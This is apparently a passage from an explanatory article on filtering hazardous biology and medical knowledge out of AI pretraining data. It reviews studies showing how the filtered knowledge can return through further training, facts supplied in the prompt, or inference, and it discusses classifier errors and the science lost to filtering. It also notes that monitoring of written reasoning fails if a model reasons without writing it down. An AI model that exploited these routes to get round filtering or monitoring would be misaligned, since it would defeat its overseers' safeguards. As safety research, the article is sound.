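These amounts are all tiny. Two million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of what the model read in pretraining, and every model in the study eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of one book, too short to cover much of medicine. The filtered model must either have already learned most of what it needed to predict medical papers, or have mainly needed to learn how such papers are written. Models that predict these papers equally well don't necessarily know the same facts. At the end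 of the extra training, the model with suppression still scored lower on tests of medical knowledge than the one with document filtering alone.

The choice of measure also explains why the studies seem to disagree widely. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers about specialised biology and found resistance to further training over 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi measured the prediction of medical papers and found that training on a book's worth of text overcame filtering alone. The models and subjects also differed, so neither figure shows how much training would restore a given fact to a frontier model.

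### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from summaries of scientific papers and asked models each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking was more useful here because it made models worse at using such text, even when it contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the broadest protection, but this also failed when the test combined further training with supplied text.

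This is consistent with the claim that missing knowledge limits retrieval, since the fact came from the prompt and not from the weights. But many current models can search the web, which limits how much safety missing knowledge can provide. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it without a model's help. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining many papers, where a capable model could help most.

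A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness. It could train a filtered model and give approved scientists a version connected to a library of restricted papers. Everyone else would get the same model without the library.

### Facts worked out from general knowledge

A model may also infer a fact that nobody taught it, as when it works out the day of the week on which a bridge opened from the date. Li and colleagues' model did this with invented drugs, deriving harmful answers from the harmless statements that filtering had left in. Critics of filtering argue that real science is full of such connections between harmless and harmful facts. A model would reconstruct a dangerous fact with the same reasoning that makes it useful, so developers can't remove that ability without making the model less useful.

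In a small experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories, leaving out all those about deadlines. It still predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model 65 per cent of the way through its training. Most of what makes these stories predictable also appears in other stories.

Specialised facts should be harder to reconstruct than the plots of children's stories, and the WMDP results suggest that they are. But O'Brien and colleagues' models were small and had not been trained to reason. A frontier model that reasons at length might work out much more from the same text. Rathi and Radford accept this possibility but add that the model would have to write out a lot of reasoning about the forbidden subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. This protection would disappear if the model could reason without writing it down.

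### Mislabelled text and lost science

No filter labels every document correctly. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A stricter threshold for flagging would keep more harmless documents in the training data, but would also let more hazardous ones through.

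When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further errors did less additional damage. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, because this took out nearly all of the medical text and left enough other text for a large model to learn from. However, the models lost some general ability.

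It's uncertain whether filtering will become easier or harder as models grow. It worked better on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues. But Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous facts, larger training sets will need more accurate filters, because the same error rate lets through more documents.

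Filtering also makes models worse at some useful science. The losses have been smaller with real text than in Li and colleagues' artificial world, but Glarou and Jaggi's document filter made their largest model worse at biology even before they added any suppression. A filtered model may answer questions about vaccines poorly, as it does questions about weapons, because relevant text was left out of its training.

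Outsiders can't easily judge how AI companies handle this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining text, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal from one of these models comes from safety tuning or from a gap in its training data.
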